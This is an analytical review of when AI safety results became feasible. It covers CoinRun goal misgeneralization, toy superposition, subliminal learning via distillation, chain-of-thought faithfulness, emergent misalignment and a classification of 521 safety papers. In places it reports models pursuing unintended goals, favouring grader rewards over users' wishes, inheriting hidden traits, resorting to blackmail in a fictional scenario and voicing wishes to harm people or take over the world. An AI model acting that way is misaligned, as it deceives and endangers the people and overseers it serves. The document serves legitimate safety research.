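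Jacob Hilton's group also came close to finding this problem in its 2020 analysis of a CoinRun network. They found a feature that seemed to detect coins, and the network appeared to value them. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), the forum post announcing the 2021 results, reports that Hilton's agent also ran past the coin when it was moved. This small change to the game exposed a problem that detailed study of the agent's internals on ordinary levels had not.

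DeepMind's 2015 Atari agents would probably not have been suitable for showing goal misgeneralization, because that requires an agent that stays competent when the game changes. According to *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on a fixed set of levels, as was usual with Atari, seem merely to memorize sequences of actions. If someone had moved the objects, such an agent would most likely have played badly, and nobody could have told what goal it had.

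The Atari agents lacked varied training, not a capable enough network. Cobbe and colleagues trained the three-layer network design from 2015 on CoinRun, and it could play unseen levels, though less well than a design from 2018. The usual way to generate random mazes uses an algorithm from 1956, and the training method that Koch's group used came out in 2017, so a simple maze version of the experiment was probably feasible that year. The CoinRun experiment itself was probably feasible in December 2018.

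### Why it took until 2021

Nearly two and a half years passed between December 2018 and May 2021. For the first nine months, hardly anyone had a reason to move the coin, because nobody had turned Christiano's published distinction into a test and CoinRun's designers were interested in overfitting.

The proposals were public after September 2019 but lacked someone to carry them out. Hubinger invited readers to run any of the experiments without asking permission. Shah had written a similar proposal but did not plan to work on it soon, and he also asked others to try. The experiment needed perhaps $100 of rented computing per training run, a small change to a free game, and someone who could train an agent. A temporary team eventually ran it, and two of its members had come up with the idea independently.

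The proposers also seem to have overestimated the difficulty. Hubinger, who was thinking of agents that search through possible plans, expected that the network might need a special component for solving optimization problems. Shah didn't think the failure required such agents, but doubted that existing networks would learn general skills in simple environments. Koch's group used a standard network and training method, and didn't claim that their agents planned. Believing that an experiment needs more capable systems can therefore delay it even when existing systems are sufficient.

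The novelty of the games explains less of the delay. Hubinger had done this work at OpenAI, which had released CoinRun nine months earlier, but the list of experiments doesn't mention CoinRun, and the follow-up suggested physics simulators, Minecraft or grid worlds. Procgen, released in December 2019, made things easier because it included a maze game and a game with keys that the group could adapt, and by 2020 someone had published code for training agents on it. That explains a few months of the delay at most, since the CoinRun test required neither the new games nor the code.

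### Is it just ordinary failure?

Machine-learning researchers knew long before 2021 that trained systems can fail when conditions change. An image classifier whose training photos show cows only in Alpine pastures may not recognize a cow on a beach, because it has learned to rely on the grass. A sceptic could say that the CoinRun agent relied on the right-hand wall in the same way, and that calling this a wrong goal makes the failure sound more dramatic but adds nothing else.

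*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, distinguishes two ways a CoinRun agent can fail. If researchers change the contrast of the picture, the agent can no longer play properly. If they move the coin, it still plays well but heads for the wrong place. An incompetent agent can cause an accident, but the harm from a competent agent with the wrong goal grows with its ability. A classifier can't fail in this second way, because it doesn't act. This seems a good reason to give goal misgeneralization its own name, even though the underlying cause, a misleading regularity in the training data, is the same as for the classifier.

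A related complaint is that the experiment was rigged, since it is unsurprising that an agent picks the unintended goal when both goals earn identical rewards in training. Hubinger had raised this worry in 2019. Koch and colleagues partly accept it, but reply that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard in complex environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger reply. Its agents trained in mazes where a small share of levels separated the goals and rewarded only the right one. With ordinary training, agents still learned the wrong goal in two of three games until such levels made up about 10% of the total.

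Simple arithmetic shows why this can happen. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. An agent that always heads for the corner, and gets nothing in those levels, averages at most 0.01 below the best possible score. If training stops within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop at this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version. Their theorem shows only that such a policy is possible, and the experiments show that training finds it.

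"Goal" may not be the right word for a habit of moving right. Koch and colleagues say an agent has a goal if describing it that way helps to predict what it does, and they don't claim that the network represents the goal anywhere. One of their later tests shows how loosely the word fits. Besides the policy, which chooses moves, the network has a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and is used in training. The critic gave its highest values near the end wall, and a visible coin made no detectable difference. But when the group made the wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going in all 114 cases where it got that far, so the policy was moving right rather than heading for the wall.

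The maze agents fit the description better, since getting to a corner from any starting point takes more than a reflex. The best evidence comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), which trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, then offered them pairs of objects in new mazes. Brown and Young gave each object a score, similar to a chess rating, and used the scores to predict choices between pairs they had held back. The predictions were right about which object was more popular 89.73% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. The agents mostly had consistent preferences between objects, although nothing in training had required this.

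### What researchers have built on it

CoinRun with a moved coin has become a standard test. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) uses it to study agents that can ask a supervisor for help. Armstrong and colleagues gave a program 50 new levels without rewards. The program proposed two possible goals, and a person chose between them. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

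Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to prevent the failure by changing which levels the agent trains on. They used regret, the gap between the best possible score in a level and the agent's own:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't. A program that finds high-regret levels and uses them more often in training will therefore find the levels that expose the wrong goal, even if nobody knows what that goal is. In the corner maze, this worked when as few as 1% of levels were of this kind. The strongest version worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was, but it needed the exact best possible score to calculate regret. When it used estimated scores instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

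Other researchers had developed these methods between 2020 and 2022 to make agents more capable and robust. A partial remedy existed at around the same time as the first demonstration, but nobody tested it on this problem for another three or four years. An earlier CoinRun result might have led someone to run that test sooner, and would have given people a concrete case to argue about in 2019.

Brown and Young studied which goal an agent learns when it trains on two tasks one after the other, as language models now do on a larger scale. Preferences from the first task often survived the second. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about whatever was new, so swapping the order of the tasks could change its final preferences. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Koch's group had seen the reverse with the yellow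 star. This suggests that such biases depend on details of the network and the pictures. Brown and Young could predict many of the results by simulating how a few numbers change during training. Each stage took only 3 million steps, so a group with a few graphics cards could have done much of this work in 2018.

The same problem arises with language models, in forms that small agents can't reproduce. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers how to train a model to report what it knows. People can train it only on questions whose answers they can check, and on those questions honest reporting may look the same as some other goal. The paper proves that training that fits more than one goal may produce goal misgeneralization.

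A model trained on graded tasks might likewise learn to do what its users want or to do whatever the grader rewards, and ordinary training gives little sign of which it has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) separates these two goals much as Koch's group separated the coin from the wall. The researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. They expected later versions to be more sensitive to beliefs about the grader, because training keeps favouring answers that the grader scores highly. Earlier work had found that reasoning about graders increased over the same run.

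## Two findings that needed only very small networks

The CoinRun experiment needed an agent that could finish a level, but superposition and subliminal learning can be demonstrated in much smaller networks. A network with 15 adjustable numbers can show superposition, and a digit classifier that trains in a minute or two on an ordinary computer can show subliminal learning. Researchers published both demonstrations after 2020 and got the idea for each from larger models.

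### Five features in two dimensions

A feature is a property of the input, such as whether a picture contains a dog's snout. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a trained network can store five features in a layer with two activations, even though the layer has room for only two directions at right angles.

They made up the data. Each input is a list *x* of feature values. Each value is zero with probability *S*, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a few hidden activations *h* and tries to rebuild it:

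*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *W*ᵀ is the table *W* with its rows and columns swapped. Each column of *W* is the direction that represents one feature in the hidden layer, and the entries of *W*ᵀ*W* measure how much each pair of directions overlaps. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the squared errors, giving more weight to errors in important features.

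Suppose there are five features and two hidden activations, and the features' directions have length 1 and point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. The overlap between neighbours is cos 72°, or 0.31, and between non-neighbours it is cos 144°, or −0.81. If only feature 1 is on, the raw outputs are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 brings the two neighbours down to zero, ReLU sets the negative outputs to zero, and only feature 1 is left.

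| Features on | Raw outputs | Final outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The first answer is too low, at 0.69 instead of 1, but the network can correct that with directions about 1.2 long and a bias of −0.45. The error in the last row is worse. Features 1 and 3 are on, but the network outputs feature 2, which is off. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of error "interference".

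How well the pentagon works depends heavily on sparsity, because features interfere with each other when they are on together. When each feature is off 90% of the time, two or more of the five are on together in only 8% of inputs, so the pentagon usually works. When each is off 80% of the time, the figure rises to 26%. When every feature is always on, the pentagon is useless.

Accordingly, the trained networks stored more features as sparsity increased. With no sparsity, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. If one member of a pair is on, the raw output for the other is −1, which ReLU removes, so the network makes a mistake only when both are on. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five features, with their directions pointing to the corners of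 a pentagon. A network without the ReLU kept only the two most important features at any sparsity, because it can't remove negative interference.

Elhage and colleagues also worked out the smallest case, with two features and one hidden activation. The network can ignore either feature or store both in opposite directions. They calculated the error of each option and found that the best one changes abruptly as sparsity and importance vary. Trained networks followed much the same pattern. With more features and dimensions, the directions formed other regular shapes, including tetrahedrons.

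### What prompted the question

The pentagon network has ten weights and five biases. Training it on ten million examples would take roughly a billion arithmetic steps, or a couple of minutes on a workstation from the early 1990s. A version with 400 features and 30 hidden activations, also in the 2022 paper, would have taken less than two days on such a machine. The standard training method dates from 1986.

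Researchers at the time came close. In the encoder problem, a popular benchmark, exactly one of *N* inputs is on and a network must reproduce the input pattern through a narrow hidden layer. *How to Solve the N Bit Encoder Problem* (Kruglyak, 1990) showed that two hidden units are enough for any *N*. *Construction of Minimal N-2-N Encoders for Any N* (Phatak, 1993) proved that two are also necessary when *N* is greater than 2.

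The pentagon shows why two hidden units can be enough. Any number of directions can fit around a circle, and when only one input is on, a suitable bias will always single it out. But the margin shrinks quickly as directions are added. With 100 directions of length 1, the correct output is only 0.002 above zero. Kruglyak and Phatak constructed their networks to find out how small an encoder could be. They did not let several inputs switch on independently and see which arrangement training would produce.

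Psychologists approached the problem from the opposite side, asking why some brain cells respond to only one thing. *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) proposes that they do so because short-term memory has to hold several items at once, and overlapping codes would blend into an ambiguous mixture, a problem known as the superposition catastrophe. The psychologists trained a small network to hold several words at the same time, which corresponds to the dense end of the 2022 experiment, where overlap stops helping.

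Neither group was trying to read the neurons of a large trained network, but the toy model grew out of that aim and the difficulty of achieving it. In 2017 Olah and colleagues showed the neuron that responded to both animal faces and car bodies, and in 2020 a group including Olah suggested that networks might spread features across neurons in this way because they have more features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues write that they began their work to understand neurons in larger models, and that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in language models. They say that superposition was not a new idea and that their contribution was to demonstrate it clearly.

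So capability did matter here, but only a little was needed. Image classifiers with such puzzling neurons existed by 2014, and Arora's group described word senses as a "linear superposition" in 2016. Anyone who had taken either observation seriously could have trained the toy model in an afternoon. In 1993 the same network would have been a curiosity, because nobody had a large network whose neurons needed explaining.

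The demonstration was useful mainly because it gave safety researchers a reason to try sparse autoencoders. It doesn't prove that real networks store features this way. The invented features are independent, and the network only has to copy them. Another experiment in the paper showed that a small network can also compute absolute values while its features overlap. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

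Researchers were still using the model three years later. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained versions with 1,000 features to study why performance improves with size. More frequent features were better represented, and most features were stored either almost fully or hardly at all. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the connections that exist between features only because the features overlap. They now think these connections are a central obstacle to explaining a whole model rather than its behaviour on one example.

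### Distillation and a liking for cats

Subliminal learning was first found in language models. It is a side effect of distillation, which means training one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Rich Caruana and colleagues had used a version of distillation by 2006, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave it its name and usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

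A digit classifier gives each image ten scores, one for each digit, and turns them into probabilities. For a certain handwritten 2, a good teacher might give the digit 3 a probability of one in a million and the digit 7 one in a billion. These numbers show that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, but they are too small to affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every score *z* by a "temperature" *T* first:

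*q*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

At a temperature of 20, the probabilities of 2, 3 and 7 in this example are in the ratio 1 to 0.50 to 0.35, so the student can learn from all of them. A small network made 146 errors on 10,000 test digits when trained normally, and 74 when it also learned to imitate a larger network, which made 67. In another test, the student never saw a 3 in training, but it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after the researchers corrected one bias. It could do this because the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits contained enough information about what a 3 looks like.

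In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student language model can also pick up traits that have nothing to do with the training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the setup. Researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a student on the numbers alone. When asked about its favourite animal, the student may answer, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

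The effect can be large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The model originally chose cats in 3.1% of answers. This rose to 91.1% after training on numbers from a cat-loving teacher, compared with 2.9% after training on numbers from an ordinary teacher. When the model was trained on the cat-loving teacher's answers to medical questions instead of its numbers, it chose cats in about 34% of answers.

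Companies now train many models on text that other models wrote, after filtering out bad examples. A taste for cats is harmless, but if a teacher's dishonesty could also pass through harmless-looking text, filtering wouldn't stop it. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes traits ranging from a love of owls to "something more dangerous", and reports that the work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

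### Learning digits from noise

Cloud's team also demonstrated the effect in a small digit classifier. The classifier uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits published in 1998. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times with different random numbers:

1. Create a network with two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs. Ten outputs stand for the digits, and three stand for nothing.
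2. Make a copy. The original becomes the teacher and the copy the student, so both have the same starting weights.
3. Train the teacher to recognize digits using only its ten digit outputs. Its three extra outputs also change, because they depend on the same hidden layers.
4. Show both networks 60,000 images of random noise and train the student to match the teacher's three extra outputs.
5. Test the student on real digits using its ten digit outputs.

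The student had never seen a digit or a digit label, and its digit outputs had never been trained. It still got 55% of the test digits right on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the original study found more than 50%.

In this setup, the student must start from the same weights as the teacher. In a similar experiment by Li and colleagues, the student reached 75.16% accuracy when it did and 9.52% when it started from different weights. It still reached 73.11% when they trained only its hidden layers, but did no better than an untrained network when they trained only the weights of its extra outputs. The weights leading to the student's digit outputs keep their random starting values throughout, but they work because the teacher's hidden layers learned to recognize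 digits while connected to output weights that had started with the same values.

Noise also worked better than real digits. Li and colleagues attribute this to the variety of random images, which exercise more of the hidden layers than pictures of digits do.

### Why one small step is enough

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the simplest case, in which the teacher takes one small training step from the shared starting weights and the student then takes one of its own. Δ is the teacher's change in weights. For any input, *J* is a table of how much each imitated output changes when each weight changes slightly.

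1. The teacher's step has changed its outputs by about *J*Δ, so that is how far the student's outputs now differ from the teacher's.
2. The student takes a step that reduces the squared difference. That step is η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η is a small positive number.
3. To see whether the two steps point the same way, multiply them weight by weight and add up the results. The sum is η‖*J*Δ‖², which can't be negative because it is a positive number times a square.

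The student therefore never moves against the teacher's step, and it moves partly along that step unless *J*Δ is zero. Since the teacher's step reduced the teacher's errors on digits, a small enough student step will tend to reduce the student's errors too. The argument doesn't depend on what the inputs or outputs mean.

For example, a teacher network with two weights might raise them by 0.03 and 0.04. If the imitated output is the first weight minus the second, it changes by −0.01. To match that change, the student lowers its first weight by 0.005 and raises its second by 0.005. The first weight moves away from the teacher's, but the second moves toward it, and the total squared distance between the student's weights and the teacher's shrinks.

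If the teacher and student start from different weights, the student also has to imitate differences that have nothing to do with the teacher's training, and the proof doesn't apply.

The theorem covers only the first training step, but the student in Kitkana and Arora's version took about 300, so they measured the agreement throughout. In 78% of steps, the student moved in a direction that improved digit recognition, but the agreement was slight, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When they removed that small component from each step, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. This is good evidence that a slight but persistent agreement causes the effect in this network.

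### Discovering an effect and demonstrating it

The digit data, distillation and a cheap enough computer all existed by 2015. Training both networks takes about a trillion arithmetic steps, which an ordinary processor of that year could do in a minute or two. By the test applied to the earlier cases, the experiment could have been run ten years earlier than it was, and a lack of capability did not cause the delay.

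But no one in 2015 had seen a trait pass through random numbers, so it would be misleading to blame this delay on a lack of attention. One can blame a lack of attention for the delay in the CoinRun result, because proposals for such experiments were already public. Here, researchers discovered the effect in strong language models and then found that a weak network could demonstrate it. Discovering an effect can require a much more capable model than demonstrating it, and a feasible date is only an estimate of when the effect could have been demonstrated.

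One could reply that research on distillation might have led to the experiment without any language models. Several studies did come close.

*Dataset Distillation* (2018) showed that training images can work much better when they are designed for a network's known starting weights. Training on ten such images raised one network's accuracy on MNIST from 12.9% to 93.8%, while a set of 100 images designed to work from any random starting weights reached only 79.5%. But the images in both sets were deliberately optimized to teach digits.

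In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) used a digit classifier (the teacher) to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled an 8, and then trained a new network (the student) only on those labeled pictures. The student classified 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace wrote that information about the teacher was being "leaked" into the data, which is close to how people now describe subliminal learning. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose work Wallace was discussing, replied that their own related experiments worked across different network designs, so the student must be learning useful features rather than copying the teacher's weights.

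The closest anyone came was in December 2019. In *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*, Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019) fed noise images to a digit classifier and trained a new network on its outputs. The new network classified 96% of real digits correctly. The researchers found this by chance and presented it as a way to steal a model.

All of these students learned from outputs or labels that stood for digits. To get from Roberts's experiment to Cloud's, someone would have had to add outputs that stood for nothing and give both networks the same starting weights. The second change would have seemed pointless to a thief, who doesn't know the victim's starting weights, but sharing them makes a large difference. Roberts's copy learned from the digit outputs on 60,000 noise images, in which every pixel was a random shade of grey, and reached only 12%. Kitkana and Arora's students averaged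 55% with the same number of images of evenly distributed random noise and three meaningless outputs. The networks differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

None of these studies tried outputs unrelated to the task, so the reply shows that an earlier discovery was possible but not that it was likely. The best evidence that it was likely is the chance finding by Roberts and colleagues, since people who experiment with noise and distillation may find odd results by accident. But they had no reason to ask whether unrelated traits would transfer. A digit classifier has no preferences, such as a favourite animal, to pass on, and few people in 2019 worried about what a model might learn from another model's harmless outputs.

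It is also unclear how strong a language model the discovery needed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found the effect in Pythia-160M, which is only slightly larger than the smallest GPT-2. The researchers trained a teacher to prefer an animal, had it write numbers, and measured how likely a student trained on those numbers was to name that animal. Someone could have tried this in 2019. But the researchers knew what to look for and tried many training settings, and the effect is much easier to notice in chatbots that answer questions about their preferences. The growing habit of training models on each other's outputs probably mattered as much as the models' ability.

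### How far the digit network explains language models

Tang and colleagues also found that a preference can pass between language models that don't share starting weights. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, the student beat every control in 97% of runs, and the median gain in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and were trained on text in a different order, the student beat every control in only 19% of runs, still far more often than chance would produce, and the median gain in those runs was 0.8 points.

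One reason may be that some of the signal is in how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then generated random sequences with the same frequencies. These sequences kept 40 to 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo, a larger family of models. Earlier studies of chatbots had found that similar changes nearly eliminated the effect.

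Researchers also disagree about which training methods allow subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer without low-rank adaptation, and Tang's group produced transfer while training every weight in Pythia-160M. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these results in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They find that transfer is typically absent when all the weights are free to change, and that low-rank adaptation or a penalty on large changes can make it strong, even though such constraints were supposed to limit side effects.

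The mechanism may also differ between digit networks and language models. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, a student language model mostly learns to add something like a steering vector to its own activations. A digit network could do the same by changing only its biases, the constants that each layer adds. But when only the biases could change, the student's accuracy on digits stayed near 10%.

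Liminal training, a remedy proposed in 2025, keeps the student close to its original behaviour early on and then gradually relaxes the constraint. It suppressed the effect in small language models, but Kitkana and Arora's digit students still reached 49% with it, compared with 55% without it. A digit experiment in 2015 would have shown that a student can inherit more than its training data appear to contain, but it would have been a poor guide to which remedies work in language models.

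## How much published safety research has needed strong models

Digit classifiers and maze agents make good examples because they are simple, but hand-picked cases can't show what is typical of safety research. The 2026 classification of 521 papers and blog posts covers far more of the field, and it found that few of them needed the strongest models of their day. But a result that did not need the best model of 2024 may still have needed a far better one than anyone had in 2019.

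### A count of 521 contributions

The author of the classification took safety work from 2019 to 2025 out of three yearly reviews of the field. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, then scored each item by how much its main result depended on frontier models:

1. The result needed no experiments on AI models. One example is a 2022 paper that defines reward hacking mathematically.
2. Weaker models were enough.
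3. Stronger models improved the work, but weaker ones also showed the main effect. In a 2025 Anthropic study, for example, both new and older models resorted to blackmail in a fictional company.
4. The result needed a frontier model. In 2024, for example, OpenAI taught o1, one of the best models of the time, to reason about written safety rules before answering.

For 44 items there was too little evidence to give a score. The other 477 came out as follows:

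| Group | Score 1 or 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scored items | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| Most cited quarter | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| Leading AI companies | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
| Everyone else | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |

Only 13 items scored 4, far fewer than there should have been if safety research generally had to wait for frontier models. But a third of the work did benefit from stronger models, and the share was nearly half among the most cited papers. Citation counts can't show whether this is because strong models lead to more important findings or because people prefer to cite papers about the chatbots they use. The companies' higher rate of 4s is also weak evidence, because it rests on nine papers compared with three.

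Scores varied more by subfield than by any other grouping. All 43 papers on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability. Among papers that evaluate what models can do or tend to do, 62.5% scored 3. Control and monitoring, which develops ways to supervise a model that may be trying to evade supervision, had the highest share of 4s, at 8.9%. Three of the six cases (dictionary learning, steering and superposition) come from interpretability, where low scores are normal.

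The share of items scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88.0% in the years up to 2022 to 61.3% in 2023, and has stayed between 61.3% and 64.8% since. The most likely cause is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave researchers a new kind of system to study. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but the share has not dropped again, which suggests that much of this research needs a competent chatbot but not the latest one.

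### How much weight the scores can bear

The author checked ten items by hand and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol's score on five. On the other five, one gave a 2 and the other a 3, and the model gave the 3 in four of those cases. The true share of work that stronger models assisted may therefore be lower than 32.9%.

The hand check provides almost no evidence about the rarest score, because none of the disagreements involved a 4. Even if 10% of all items deserved a 4, a random sample of ten would contain none about a third of the time. A better check used 100 items and three versions of the scoring instructions. The model gave 5% of the items a 4 under the version that most favored finding dependence on capability, and none under the other two. So the low figure doesn't depend on the exact wording, although one model could make the same mistake under all three versions.

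The sample also leaves out unpublished work inside the companies, where researchers have access to models that nobody else can use. All three reviews date from 2023 or later, so they include only the older papers that reviewers still thought worth listing. The 88.0% may therefore not apply to everything published before 2023.

### Below the frontier is not the same as feasible in 2019

The scale compares each paper with the best models of its own time, which is its most important limitation for judging the years before 2020. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues tested a way to make networks more robust by disturbing their activations during training. They used an image classifier design from 2015, a text classifier from 2021 and a version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model. The paper scored 2 because none of these was near the frontier in 2024. Somebody could have run the image experiment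 before 2020, but not the one on Llama 2, which was far more capable than the language models of 2019.

The scale also shifts as the best models improve. Abilities that were once rare become common, and a study that relies on them no longer scores 4. The share of studies scoring 4 fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025, but this doesn't mean researchers were using less capable models.

Scoring the same papers against the technology of 2019 would take more work:

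1. Find the weakest system that shows the main effect, which may be weaker than any system in the paper.
2. Work out which ability the effect depends on, such as following instructions, and look for a system that had this ability by the end of 2019.
3. Check the remaining requirements for a feasible date, such as the method and the computing power.
4. Rerun a sample of the experiments on systems from 2019, because a judgement from reading alone could easily be wrong.

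Only the 12.4% of items that needed no experiments on models would pass almost automatically. The 52.0% that scored 2 would have to go through all four steps, as would the papers that scored 3, since some of those may have used a chatbot where a digit classifier would have been enough. The overall pass rate could therefore be anywhere from about an eighth to a large majority. The change after 2022 suggests that many recent papers would fail, because they study systems that converse and follow instructions, which no language model did well in 2019.

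### Reasoning that has to help the model

Research on written reasoning, for example, had to wait for strong models. Language models often answer better if they first write out their reasoning, which is called a chain of thought. Reading it could help people supervise the models, but only if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model reached its answer.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers depend on the reasoning it writes out, using an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If it matched the answer the model gave after its full reasoning, the remaining sentences had made no difference. They also inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed, reworded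 the reasoning, and replaced it with rows of dots.

The results varied greatly between tasks. Written reasoning raised accuracy on algebra problems from 28% to 43% and changed the answer more than 60% of the time, but on three sets of science questions it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit did not come just from having more time to compute. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against a hidden code in the phrasing. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check these results against the model's real reasoning, because they had no independent way to observe it.

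Lanham's group then tried smaller models. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than the largest one did, so by this measure its reasoning was more faithful. Models with fewer than 13 billion weights gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, so there was little point in asking whether they relied on it. In a separate test on addition, the two smallest models, with 0.8 and 1.6 billion weights, couldn't reliably give an answer in the requested form, and the group left them out. The larger was about the size of the full GPT-2.

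A researcher could have run part of the experiment before 2020. In 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues published the algebra problems that Lanham's group later used, along with worked solutions, and trained networks to write such solutions. A researcher could have cut those solutions short or put mistakes in them. But testing a network trained to imitate worked algebra would have shown little about a general model that explains its answers on any subject. Such models arrived with GPT-3 in 2020, and chain-of-thought prompting became widely known in early 2022, so Lanham's study came at most three years after it became feasible.

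### Bad advice and small models

It is harder to say when emergent misalignment could first have been shown. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer about 6,000 coding requests with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes expressed a wish to hurt people or take over the world. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this didn't happen when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as teaching material.

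*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that the original team had picked because they showed interesting behaviour, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Smaller models soon showed behaviour similar to emergent misalignment, which at first looked like a discovery about strong models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, cars and other subjects, which caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Edward Turner and colleagues then trained much smaller models on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* (2025), Tennant, Timm and colleagues also found that medical advice had a far larger effect than code on a small Llama model.

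*Chasing Emergent Misalignment, Part 2*, a blog post, puts the misalignment rate in Turner's smallest model, a Qwen model with half a billion weights, at about 8%. When the blogger tried to reproduce the effect in a Google model four times that size, none of its 40 answers were misaligned. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026), versions of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights gave misaligned answers to between 27% and 35% of questions outside their training subject.

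But small models may have reproduced only the easier half of the finding. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights, on insecure code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Training on bad medical advice had a significant effect on all 12, but that advice is much closer to the test questions, which are about harm and people's safety.

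Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested how much this closeness matters. They rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Changing the original format cut the misalignment rate by about half on average, in both directions. They also found that answers were less misaligned when the test question was farther from the training examples in the original model's activations, with an average correlation of −0.73. The smallest models to show emergent misalignment were trained on bad advice and then asked for opinions, which is a smaller change than going from code to world domination.

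### Half a billion weights in 2019 and in 2024

The Qwen result doesn't show that Betley's experiment was feasible in 2019. The model has half a billion weights, fewer than the full GPT-2, but the number of weights is a bad guide to what a model can do. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores about 25%. Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 2024, scores 47.5%, slightly more than a Llama 2 model with 14 times as many weights. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the exam in 2020, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored 43.9%, and versions with up to 13 billion did about as well as guessing. Newer models may have seen similar questions in training, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the same model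 also solves 41.6% of a standard set of primary-school maths problems.

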